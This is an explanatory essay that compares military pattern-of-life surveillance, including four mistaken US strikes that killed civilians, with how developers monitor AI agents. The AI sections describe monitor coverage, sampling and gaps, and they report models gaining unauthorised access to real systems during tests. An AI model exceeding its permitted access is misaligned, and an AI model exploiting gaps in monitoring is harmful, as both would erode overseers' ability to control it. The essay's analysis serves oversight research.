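# Inferring intent from long observation: pattern-of-life analysis and the monitoring of AI agents

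## What pattern-of-life analysis is, and what overseers of AI agents observe

Pattern-of-life analysis is a method of military and intelligence surveillance. Analysts watch a person or a place for hours, weeks or months, work out the ordinary routine, and infer from it who the people are, what role they play and what they intend to do. American special operations forces made it a central technique in Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2000s, relying largely on video from drones and other aircraft. Commanders have used the results to plan raids, arrests and airstrikes, and some of those strikes killed people whom analysts had misjudged.

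Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar task. An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, running commands, editing files or browsing the web with little human direction. When an agent does something harmful or strange, somebody has to work out what it was trying to do. Here, *intent* means the outcome a person or machine acts to bring about, as distinct from what the action happens to cause. For example, an agent that deletes a colleague's files may have wanted them gone, or may have mistaken them for leftover files of its own. *Misattribution* is the error of assigning an agent a goal, belief or identity that it does not have.

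### Origins in Iraq and Afghanistan

*Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a UK Ministry of Defence note on military doctrine, defines surveillance as any systematic watching of places, people or things, whether by eye, camera or electronic sensor. Pattern-of-life analysis is a narrower term for the analysis of surveillance gathered over a long period.

Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell described the method in *Employing ISR* (2008), where ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. All three were serving officers, and Michael Flynn was then director of intelligence at US Central Command. They drew on the work of special operations task forces between 2004 and 2007, which faced what they called a "low-contrast" enemy. An airfield or a warship stands out from its surroundings, but an insurgent lives in an ordinary house, drives an ordinary car and makes his calls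 among millions of others. The UK Ministry of Defence makes the same distinction in terms of resolution, saying that observers need to recognise organisations when facing a state's forces and individuals when facing a violent extremist network.

The task forces responded by concentrating their aircraft on a few places and keeping them there. They called this the "Unblinking Eye", round-the-clock aerial surveillance of known or suspected terrorist sites and individuals. It led to two further techniques. In a vehicle follow, aircraft track a car from stop to stop, which is difficult and often takes several aircraft. In nodal analysis, analysts record every place the target visits and every person he meets, gradually mapping meeting houses, sources of money and weapons stores. For the last phases of a hunt, Flynn and colleagues recommended three orbits (three aircraft overhead at all hours)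 over one set of targets. The three officers thought it a mistake to spread aircraft across many targets for short periods, as conventional units tended to do, and accepted that some units would have to go without.

In nodal analysis, each contact can give analysts a new place to watch, so suspicion spreads from the first target to the people he meets. But an insurgent commander also meets people for ordinary reasons, such as buying bread or visiting his mother. A line on the map between two people shows only that they met, and analysts need further evidence to tell whether someone he met stores weapons or just sold him bread.

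Flynn and colleagues supported the method by citing hundreds of successful raids and the interim findings of a Defense Department study that massed, persistent collection played an important part in special operations' success. They did not say how many raids went to the wrong house, and they were arguing for a much larger fleet of surveillance aircraft. Their article is good evidence of how practitioners worked and what they believed, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

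### Where the method enters the targeting cycle

The task forces organised their work as a loop of five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse (F3EA). Later versions add a sixth step, disseminate (F3EAD).

1. *Find.* An informant or an intercepted signal supplies a start point, such as a house or a phone. Airborne cameras have too narrow a field of view to search a city unaided.
2. *Fix.* Aircraft and other sensors follow the target until analysts know exactly where he is.
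3. *Finish.* A force captures or kills him.
4. *Exploit.* Soldiers collect papers, phones and computers from the site, and interrogators question the people they have detained.
5. *Analyse.* Analysts turn this material into a better picture of the network and into new start points, which begin the loop again.
6. *Disseminate.* The results go to the other units and agencies that need them, sometimes within moments and sometimes after slower study.

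Most pattern-of-life analysis takes place between the first start point and the finish. The best-known case in Flynn and colleagues is the hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whom an American airstrike killed in June 2006. The airstrike was a small fraction of the effort. Before it, the task force used more than 600 hours of surveillance and reconnaissance to track and observe his network, equivalent to one aircraft watching continuously for 25 days.

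Pattern-of-life analysis also informs the decision to act. Video analysts sat in the same operations centre as the people who would order a raid. When something happened on the screen, the two groups rewound the footage together to judge whether it was a "trigger event", which the team had agreed to treat as grounds for action. Meanwhile, colleagues elsewhere kept watching the live picture. The team could then raid, call an airstrike, bring in another sensor or keep observing. The three officers counted it as a strength that the team could go from observing a target to acting against it within minutes.

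The designers of this cycle called exploitation and analysis the main effort, and they normally preferred capture to killing because a prisoner can talk. This preference affects the method's accuracy as well as the amount of intelligence it produces. A raid gives the analysts a chance to learn that they were wrong, because they can check the man's name and papers, talk to his neighbours and question him. An airstrike destroys much of that evidence, and unless somebody goes to the site afterwards, the analysts may have nothing to correct a mistake about who was there.

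### Three kinds of source and three inferences

Flynn and colleagues wanted each source in the cycle to check the others, because none was enough on its own. Signals intelligence, which includes phone metadata (which phone contacted which, when and from where, but not what was said), can locate a target but may not show who is holding the phone. Video can track a man without identifying him. Human sources can report what someone intends but may not be able to give his exact location.

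From this mixture analysts draw three inferences, and they can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

The first is identity, where long observation helps most clearly. Video analysts came to recognise a target by his gait, his dress, his companions and the way he parked, and the task forces treated these as high-confidence indicators. But such signs show only that the man seen today is the man seen yesterday. Identifying him by name requires another source, such as an informant, an intercepted call or a photograph.

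Analysts next judge the person's role. Somebody who visits a commander's house every week might be a courier, a financier, a cousin or the landlord. Analysts decide which from the people he meets and the places he goes, so the weakness of nodal analysis directly affects their judgment.

Inferring intent means working out what the watched person is about to do. After enough hours, analysts have a baseline of the person's routine and can easily spot a departure from it, but a departure is only unusual. Suppose a man who has driven home at six every evening for a month drives one night to a farmhouse instead and loads heavy sacks into his car. The video establishes that he broke his habit, but not whether the sacks hold explosives or fertiliser, or, if they hold fertiliser, what he wants it for. In the division of labour that Flynn and colleagues laid out, human sources supplied intent because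 the camera alone could not.

### Signature strikes, deliberate strikes and dynamic strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern that the attackers associate with militants. The best-known examples come from the Central Intelligence Agency's drone campaign in Pakistan. The attackers don't need to know a man's name, because the case against him rests on his role, and sometimes his intention, which analysts infer from what he does and where he does it. Analysts also use pattern-of-life analysis in attacks on named individuals, to help confirm that the man in view is the man on the list. The same hours of video can therefore support two different claims, that someone is the particular person the attackers were looking for or that he is the kind of person they attack.

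Military planners also distinguish types of targeting by time. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for targeting, divides it into deliberate and dynamic. *Deliberate* targeting is for targets that planners know exist and have either scheduled action against or are ready to attack on call. *Dynamic* targeting is for targets of opportunity, which planners did not anticipate or did not select in time for the current planning cycle, and it usually takes place within the current 24-hour period of operations. Deliberate targets go through a six-phase cycle that includes a systematic study of the target and an analysis of the available means, which leaves time for argument, while the same judgements about a dynamic strike must be made within hours or minutes.

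The Joint Chiefs of Staff give timing as the primary difference between deliberate and dynamic strikes, and the labels do not indicate how strong the evidence is. A dynamic strike may hit a man who has just come into view but whom analysts have studied for a year, and a deliberate strike may rest on months of footage of the wrong family. Signature strikes and strikes on named people can each be either deliberate or dynamic. More time gives analysts the opportunity to look for evidence against their first interpretation, though they may not use it.

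### The record of an AI agent

An AI agent starts with a prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set it up and a request from a user. The model usually writes a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that it produces before it acts or answers. It then makes a tool call, a structured request to run a command, open a file, search the web or send a message. The result comes back as more text, the model reasons again, and the loop repeats, sometimes for hours. The run ends with an output, such as an answer, a report or a changed piece of software. The sequence of steps in one run is a *trajectory*, and its written record is the *transcript*.

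Companies can also run many copies of one model at once, on different jobs or on parts of the same job. The copies start from the same trained network and differ in what their users have asked and what they have encountered while working. A military analyst learns a man's routine by watching him repeat it from day to day. A single agent may exist for one task and carry no memory into the next, but an overseer can learn what the model ordinarily does in a given situation by comparing thousands of its runs.

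An *overseer* is the person or AI system responsible for watching an agent and judging its conduct. An AI model or program called a *monitor* does much of the reading of the agent's record and scores or flags it. Three large developers described such arrangements for their own internal agents in 2026.

The most detailed account is the risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April. One monitor, itself a Claude model, read what the agents wrote, including their reasoning. It covered most internal users and all of their traffic from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). A second monitor also read the prompts, both for a 25 per cent sample of the exchanges in which agents on those scaffolds took actions and for everything the first monitor had flagged. Most transcripts contain many actions, so the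 sample is likely to include at least one exchange from each. If exchanges are sampled independently, the chance is about 94 per cent for a run of ten, and each prompt also contains earlier parts of the run. Other traffic got far lighter coverage. Further filters and automatic summaries narrowed the flagged material to about 50 trajectories a week, which researchers read by hand. Anthropic also logged all trajectories from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and most of those from evaluations, so that investigators could review them later.

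The monitoring had a gap in its coverage of evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of August, says the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and added a real-time classifier to its evaluation environments. The classifier blocks an attempt to break out before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

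OpenAI reports broader coverage. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT‑6 Astra in September, the company monitors every trajectory in full, including chains of thought, when it develops or uses Astra and similar models internally. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team had worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into internally deployed agents. They were still improving its coverage but gave no figure for it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could redact what they had shared or leave the exercise without public notice.

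### The two observers compared

The overseer of an AI agent seems to have an easier task than the military analyst, who must infer identity, role and intent. The log normally shows which model acted, and the prompt contains the job it was given, so almost all the difficulty is in inferring intent. Shah and Farquhar use the term "model forensics" for investigating suspicious behaviour to find out whether malign intent caused it.

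The July incidents show that a model's intent can still be hard to establish. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had the models' reasoning and actions to study, but a month later it still had not determined how far they had realized that the systems were real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. It was rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment to find out.

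A military analyst watching a person on a screen is also human, and so knows from experience what hunger, fear, grief and family duty make people do. This knowledge can fail across cultures, but it helps the analyst think of innocent explanations. An AI model learned from human writing and reasons in human words, so an overseer reading its transcript readily thinks of the same explanations, but with much less assurance that they apply.

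| | Military analyst | Overseer of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Video with a narrow view and gaps, plus phone data | Often a full log, though some monitors read only samples |
| Reasoning | Reaches the analyst through informants, intercepts or prisoners | Written chain of thought, which may not be a reliable guide |
| Identity and role | Analyst must infer both | Log and prompt usually give both |
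| Second attempt | Cannot replay the day | Can rerun the agent with something changed |
| Kind of mind | Human, with motives the analyst shares | Unfamiliar, with no assurance of human motives |

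## Four mistaken strikes and how the surveillance was read

The US government has admitted killing civilians by mistake in four strikes that followed sustained surveillance. The strikes hit a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010, a compound near the Afghan–Pakistani border in 2015, a car in Kabul in 2021 and a shepherd in Syria in 2023. In the convoy and car strikes, observers mistook ordinary activity for the start of an attack. In Syria, they mistook the shepherd for another man. In 2015, they were apparently right that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda, but did not know that it held two hostages. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) similarly distinguishes misidentified targets from civilians whom nobody detected.

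The convoy strike is by far the best documented case. In 2011, after a court challenge, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an Army file on it of more than 2,000 pages. The file includes interviews and a timed transcript of the radio and cockpit talk. According to Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, it is the only public record of what a drone crew did and said during a live operation. The other three strikes are documented in official summaries, some redacted extracts, officials' remarks and news reporting.

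### The convoy in Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters set down a 12-man US special forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Their orders did not let them start searching until 6:15, so they waited in the dark and listened to the Taliban on the radio. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of a long essay based on the Army file, reports that they heard Taliban commanders calling for fighters to gather. Then a soldier saw headlights flashing to the north, and what looked like an answer from the south. At 4:45 the team's commander reported, based on what his men had overheard, that two groups of Taliban were closing in from those directions.

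At 4:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship reported that the northern headlights belonged to three vehicles, five or six kilometres from the troops and coming towards them. The team's air controller, an airman who relayed messages between its commander and the aircraft, replied at once that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". He had not seen the vehicles, and as Holder points out, only their presence in the area connected them with the radio messages. From then on the observers mostly looked for grounds to attack, above all weapons, and hardly asked who the passengers were.

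The passengers were more than 30 civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and parents taking children to see relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted. They travelled together and in the dark because they were afraid of the Taliban.

A Predator drone with a crew in Nevada took over surveillance at about 5:10. Video analysts in Florida watched the same footage and typed what they saw into a chat window, and the drone's pilot decided what to pass on by radio to the controller at Khod. The observation lasted just under four hours, from the gunship's report to the strike. Almost everything the passengers did in that time was normal for a long drive on bad roads, but the crew and the controller interpreted most of it as a sign of hostile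 intent.

| What the observers saw | How the crew or controller read it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles heading towards Khod before dawn | "Tactical" movement towards the troops | Families crossing Taliban country together for safety |
| Cold spots on men's chests in the infrared picture, and no clear sign of rifles | Weapons hidden under clothing | The men had no weapons |
| A scuffle at the back of a truck | Possible use of human shields | Uncertain; analysts had just reported a man helping a child into another vehicle |
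| A third vehicle joining the first two | A grouping of forces | Travellers keeping together |
| Passengers getting out to pray | What Taliban fighters do | The normal dawn prayer |
| A turn to the west, away from Khod | A flanking manoeuvre | A roundabout route to the main highway |

The pilot used the phrase "definite tactical movement" within minutes of arriving. He later told investigators that he meant movement unlike the random way "you would expect normal civilians to move or drive". The crew and the analysts also believed they had seen a few rifles, but nobody found any in the wreckage.

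At about 6:50 two F-15 jets, which the ground commander had not wanted, flew over the area, and the vehicles turned west, away from the troops. This should have helped the passengers, but the controller heard the Taliban start to talk about stopping movement just as the jets appeared, which must have made the link with the convoy look stronger. He told the pilot that the vehicles were trying either to outflank the team or to avoid contact, both of which fighters do. When an investigator later asked him whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he answered, "travelled north". The observers treated driving towards Khod as an attack, driving west as preparation for one, and the absence of weapons as concealment. Short of turning round and going home, the passengers could have done almost nothing that the observers would have held in their favour.

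Some people watching the same video read it differently, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* traces what happened to their objections. At 5:36 the analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle, and soon after, two. The sensor operator, who ran the drone's camera, swore and said he doubted anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children and slow to report a rifle. He passed the report on as "two possible children", although the analysts' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them into the record, had no such qualifier. Two hours later the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew suggested early teens, the analysts agreed, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By then nobody in the exchange was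 treating the children as a sign that these might be families.

The analysts also disputed the flanking theory. At about 7:10 the senior analyst typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking. She had noticed them pass every road that would have taken them round to Khod. The crew's intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell and that the jets had spooked the drivers. The pilot never passed her view on to the controller. He told investigators that he had made the most conservative call, meaning the one that kept the soldiers on the ground safe, but an investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean not firing.

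The last objection came from a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived at the team's headquarters in Kandahar soon after 8:00. He looked at the video and the logs and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that nothing in the video indicated a hostile act or hostile intent, and the officers agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. They did not tell the ground commander, who had meanwhile heard more Taliban radio traffic and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages. He took this as a sign of an imminent attack and concluded that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement. He said later that he had told headquarters he was going to strike, but the logs available to the investigators stopped well before then. A more senior commander at Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton, had also been pressing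 for a strike. He told the investigators several times that the vehicles showed a suspicious "pattern of life" and were getting closer to Khod, though he had not looked at a map.

At about 8:45 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were by then 12 to 21 kilometres from the troops, by different measurements. The survivors did not try to run. An observer reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Village elders named 23 dead, and the US Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths, though its investigators identified only 15 or 16. Another 12 people went to military hospitals with injuries.

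### Who was to blame for Uruzgan

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a summary from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, put most of the blame on the drone crew and the command posts. It found that the crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to analyse the situation and give the ground commander the evidence that the convoy was not hostile. According to the summary, the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going, though he had shown "tactical patience" in waiting several hours. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

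One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm a good target, and 13 where it altered the analysts' assessments to fit. The crew's squadron commander objected that the controller had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived, and that the crew's grumbling stayed on its own intercom. Geographical Imaginations finds some merit in both accounts, and the timings support that. The controller had called the vehicles bad 15 minutes before the drone's camera was on them. The crew took over this interpretation and sustained it for more than three hours while the evidence against it accumulated.

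Holder instead blames the observers' preoccupation with meeting the legal conditions for a strike. He argues that they worked to find the required weapons, adult men and threatening movement instead of asking whether the passengers were fighters. He does not accuse them of knowingly mislabelling civilians. McHale had found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which Holder considers part of the problem, because observers can satisfy every legal condition and still be wrong about what they are seeing.

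Holder also argues that nobody in the transcript considered that the passengers might be civilians. This describes the crew and the controller well, but the transcript covers only the crew's own talk and its radio traffic. Interviews elsewhere in the file show that an analyst and a lawyer had serious doubts, which never reached the man who gave the order.

### Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul, August 2021

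The Kabul strike came in the last days of the American withdrawal, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at the airport on 26 August 2021. According to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), officials had intelligence that another attack at the airport would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts saw a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound, and they followed it for about eight hours.

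The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based nutrition charity. The New York Times (2021) reconstructed his day and found an innocent explanation for each act that had worried the analysts. He had stopped at the supposed hideout to pick up a colleague's computer on the way to the office. The heavy objects in his boot were canisters of water for his family. The analysts had also wrongly concluded that a package loaded into the car contained explosives.

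This was partly a case of mistaken identity, since the observers were looking for one particular car. But officials later said they knew little about the driver, so the case against him rested on what he did that day. That case was weaker than the number of suspicious acts suggested. Loading heavy containers into a car looked alarming only because he had visited the compound, and the visit mattered because of the warning about the Corolla. If the observers had the wrong car, they had very little reason to suspect either the visit or the containers.

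The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children, the youngest aged two. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike and told reporters that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though he thought an observer could easily have missed the child at the time. Within minutes of the strike, analysts reported that civilians might be dead, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children had been killed. But in public, officials called it a "righteous strike". Mediaite's *Last U.S. Missile Strike in Afghanistan War Killed 7 Children, 3 Adults* recounts that they pointed to secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. On 17 September, a week after the Times and The Washington Post had published reconstructions of the strike, General Frank McKenzie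 of Central Command admitted that the dead had no connection with Islamic State.

Said blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", as The Intercept (2021) reported, and found no violation of the laws of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and to see, evidence for what one already believes. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the outcome, in which the defence secretary accepted two senior commanders' advice that nobody deserved a penalty. In the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union said that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality". She and the inspector general largely agree on the psychology, but he treated the bias as an honest error, while she saw it as a reason to ask how many earlier strikes had gone the same way.

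### Lotfi Hassan Misto, May 2023

Lotfi Hassan Misto was a former bricklayer who kept sheep and chickens in Qorqanya, a town in northwest Syria. On 3 May 2023 he had breakfast with his family, took the sheep out, and stopped for tea with his brother. They parted at about 11:30. At 11:42 a missile from an American drone killed Misto and several of the sheep. US Central Command announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader.

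A year later the military admitted that it had killed the wrong man. In *US forces thought they killed a terrorist in Syria* (2024), a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, a defence official says that observers had followed Misto for some time because they mistook him for their target. The official would not say for how long. Neighbours remembered aircraft overhead for about two weeks. The military has not disclosed who the real target was, what first led the observers to Misto, or how the target got away.

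So there is no list of misread acts to compare with those from Uruzgan and Kabul, and there may have been no such acts. Misto is publicly known to have tended animals, gone to the mosque and drunk tea, none of which looks like preparation for an attack. But observers who are sure they have found a wanted man don't need him to do anything suspicious. A fugitive commander might well live quietly and keep sheep, so a quiet life would not have convinced them that Misto was someone else. If they misidentified him at the start, they then watched two weeks of reliable video of the wrong man.

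Most of the evidence that might have corrected the observers was not in the surveillance footage. Just Security's *Death by Drones* reports that experts thought al-Qaeda would be very unlikely to operate in that area, because a rival group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, controlled it. The observers could have considered this before the strike. Afterwards, no armed group announced a martyr, as groups usually do when a leader dies, and Misto's relatives and neighbours said he had no connection with any of them. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, records that two weeks after the strike one defence official was no longer confident that it had killed an al-Qaeda leader. Another conceded that Misto was not the original target but still believed he belonged to al-Qaeda.

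A brigadier general with a team of ten investigated for five months and interviewed more than 40 witnesses. The published summary attributes the death to misidentification, finds that the strike complied with the law, and mentions "several issues that could be improved" without naming them. The defence official blamed confirmation bias and insufficient "red teaming", meaning that too few people were assigned to challenge the team's reasoning. According to CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian*, the investigation recommended no action against anyone. Oona Hathaway, the law professor who co-wrote the study of mistakes in war, told the Post that with so little information public, it was hard to judge whether anyone had been reckless.

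### Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, January 2015

Observers in the first three cases misjudged people they could see, but the fourth strike, in January 2015, killed two people whom observers had apparently never seen. That April, President Barack Obama announced that an American counterterrorism operation in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan had killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker. Al-Qaeda had held both hostage for years. Press reports identified the operation as a CIA drone strike.

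The White House described hundreds of hours of surveillance, which was near-continuous in the days before the attack. From this, officials had concluded that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were there. They were not aiming at a named person, which makes this a signature strike. They seem to have been right that the compound was al-Qaeda's, since the strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader. They had not known that he was there either.

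According to press reports at the time, the first hint of a mistake came when officers watching the aftermath saw six bodies removed from the rubble instead of the four they expected. The error may have arisen because aerial observers count the people who go in and out of a building, and captors have every reason to keep a hostage indoors. Watching for longer would have revealed more about the guards but nothing about the prisoners. The observers could reasonably have said that they had seen no civilians, but to conclude that there were none, they needed some reason to think that a civilian inside would have come into view.

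Obama took responsibility, said an initial assessment had found the operation consistent with the government's guidelines, and promised a full review. The government has published far less about this strike than about the one in Uruzgan. It has not disclosed what first drew attention to the compound, or whether any analyst had raised the possibility of hostages.

### What the cases share and where they differ

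In at least three of the four cases, the observers had a firm belief before most of the surveillance took place. In Uruzgan it came from radio intercepts, and in Kabul from a warning about a car. In Syria the observers believed they knew who Misto was, on grounds that remain secret. None of these starting points was foolish. There were Taliban fighters around Khod, and Islamic State had just bombed the airport. The observers went wrong in connecting the general threat to these particular people, which they did early and did not reconsider.

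In Kabul and Syria, the public correction also came from outside the group that had decided to strike. Reporters spoke to Ahmadi's employer and family, and to Misto's neighbours, and had a convincing account within two weeks of each strike. The military took another week to admit the mistake in Kabul and nearly a year in Syria. In Uruzgan, the Army's own investigators corrected the account, helped by survivors they interviewed in hospital.

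Time pressure can excuse only some of the mistakes. In Kabul the observers expected a bomb at any moment. In Uruzgan the ground commander believed that the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but the officer arranging air support from Kandahar thought it would take 35 to 45 minutes, the lieutenant leading the helicopters at least a couple of hours, and one of his pilots about three. All of these estimates were for a convoy that would turn round and attack. The urgency came partly from interpreting the convoy as a threat. The people at headquarters who wanted to stop and search the vehicles thought they were just driving away, and so had no reason to hurry.

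The government has published nothing that indicates a comparable deadline in the other two strikes. The observers in Syria may have had two weeks, and those in 2015 had hundreds of hours. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) quotes a Central Command spokesman who said that targeting staff in many combat situations "do not have the luxury of time". But Khan also read a wider set of records and visited the sites, and found that civilians frequently died in strikes planned well in advance too.

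The cases differ most in whether the observers could have seen evidence of the mistake. In Uruzgan, analysts saw the children and reported them in a chat window three hours before the strike, and a better way of passing on disagreement might have saved everyone in the convoy. In Kabul, a child was on screen for perhaps two minutes. Observers could see Misto's routine, but it fitted a shepherd and a fugitive posing as one about equally well, so they needed an independent check on his identity. If the hostages in the 2015 compound never came outdoors, no analyst could have found them in the footage, however sceptical.

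## How often pattern-of-life targeting is wrong

The public knows about those four strikes because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often the method fails. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate because they don't know how many people analysts have judged to be legitimate targets after long observation, or how many of those people were someone else or were doing something innocent. Reporters, researchers and the Pentagon have instead counted civilian deaths, which include people killed by bombs that missed and passers-by who walked into the blast, as well as people whose identity or actions analysts misjudged.

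### What the Pentagon's casualty files contain

The best evidence on causes comes from Khan's study for The New York Times. The military had assessed at least 2,866 reports of civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and the newspaper obtained 1,311 of these assessments through information requests and lawsuits. In 216 of them, the military had judged the report credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military considered credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they could find the exact point of impact and talk to survivors and witnesses.

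| Cause of civilian harm | In the Pentagon's records | At the sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
| The strike set off further explosions | Nearly a third of acknowledged casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
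| Someone entered the target area after the launch | More than half of credible cases, 10% of acknowledged casualties | No figure |

One strike can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

These percentages cover only strikes that harmed civilians, so the 17 per cent isn't the share of all strikes in which analysts misjudged the target. The sample is also small. If the 35 fully investigated cases are the base, 17 per cent is six incidents. The reporters could investigate only places they could reach and where they found someone to talk to, which probably favoured large strikes on towns and villages.

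Even so, the gap between 4 and 17 per cent is what we would expect if the military rarely discovers its own misidentifications. Strike video shows when a passer-by walks into the picture seconds before impact, but if analysts mistake a farmer for a fighter and a missile kills him, the video looks like that of a successful strike. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague wrote that with few troops on the ground, the military should expect to undercount misidentifications systematically. They cited research that ranked misidentification as one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations.

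In one of Khan's cases, from July 2016, a special operations task force watched pickup trucks carry people to three "staging areas" at the edge of Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and concluded that Islamic State fighters were assembling for a counterattack. It bombed the three sites shortly before 3 a.m. and reported 85 fighters dead. Survivors said that some 200 villagers had made the same journey every night for a month, to shelter in the houses farthest from the fighting. The Times counted more than 120 dead villagers, while the military accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Residents also said that drones had been overhead for weeks, which they had found reassuring. Anyone watching those houses for that long could have seen the nightly journey, but the drones may have been directed at something else.

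The other case, that November, began with a report of an explosives factory north of Raqqa. Operators saw white bags, which they took for ammonium nitrate, and trucks that stopped at Islamic State checkpoints. Reviewers examined six months of imagery of the compound only after the strike had killed people, and concluded that it was "more likely a cotton gin". They could judge the site's purpose better from a long record of its routine than operators could from a brief look.

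### Planned strikes and quick ones

At the sites the Times visited, Khan found that misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in other strikes, even though planners of these deliberate strikes may have weeks or months of film and several working groups to study it. In one deliberate strike, in January 2017, American forces attacked what they believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters in East Mosul. They hit three family homes and killed 16 people, leaving three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched.

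The sample contains perhaps six misidentifications, too few for "just as frequently" to support a precise comparison. The phrase could also refer to the number of mistakes or to the rate per strike. Dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the campaign, so if each type produced the same number of mistakes, the rate per planned strike would be much higher. The reporters had no list of planned strikes that hit the right people, or of those cancelled after a closer look. Their finding still casts some doubt on the view that haste explains most errors.

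A long planning period also doesn't mean that anyone watched the target for long. Before an attack on Tabqa, in Syria, in March 2017, commanders chose two supposed headquarters and then waited for allied troops to approach the town. The military's review found that the intelligence on each building came from a single report that was months old. Analysts had one minute of video of the first target and less than two minutes of the second. The strikes on Tabqa killed at least ten civilians.

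### Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan

In Yemen and Somalia, American forces often couldn't watch their targets continuously. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes a leaked Pentagon study of how the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret raids and strikes, tracked its targets there between January 2011 and summer 2012. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the American base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Aircraft could spend half their flying time getting there and back. Keeping three orbits over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day. Whenever commanders massed aircraft over one man before a strike, they stopped watching others. The study calls these gaps "blinks".

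Intercepted signals supplied more than half of the intelligence on targets. But the military received only 160 reports of mobile phone data a month in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with 8,900 in Afghanistan. Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The Intercept that signals are also easy to fake. Three quarters of the operations were strikes, which left few prisoners or documents to check the intelligence against.

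The study reported a lower rate of successful strikes against listed targets than in Iraq or Afghanistan, and attributed this to a shortage of aircraft and equipment. It treated the problem mainly as one of efficiency and gave little attention to whether the strikes had killed the wrong people. The military was then seeking more drones and bases, so it had a reason to emphasise shortages. The study is good evidence that surveillance meant to be continuous was often interrupted, but it gives no figure for mistaken identity.

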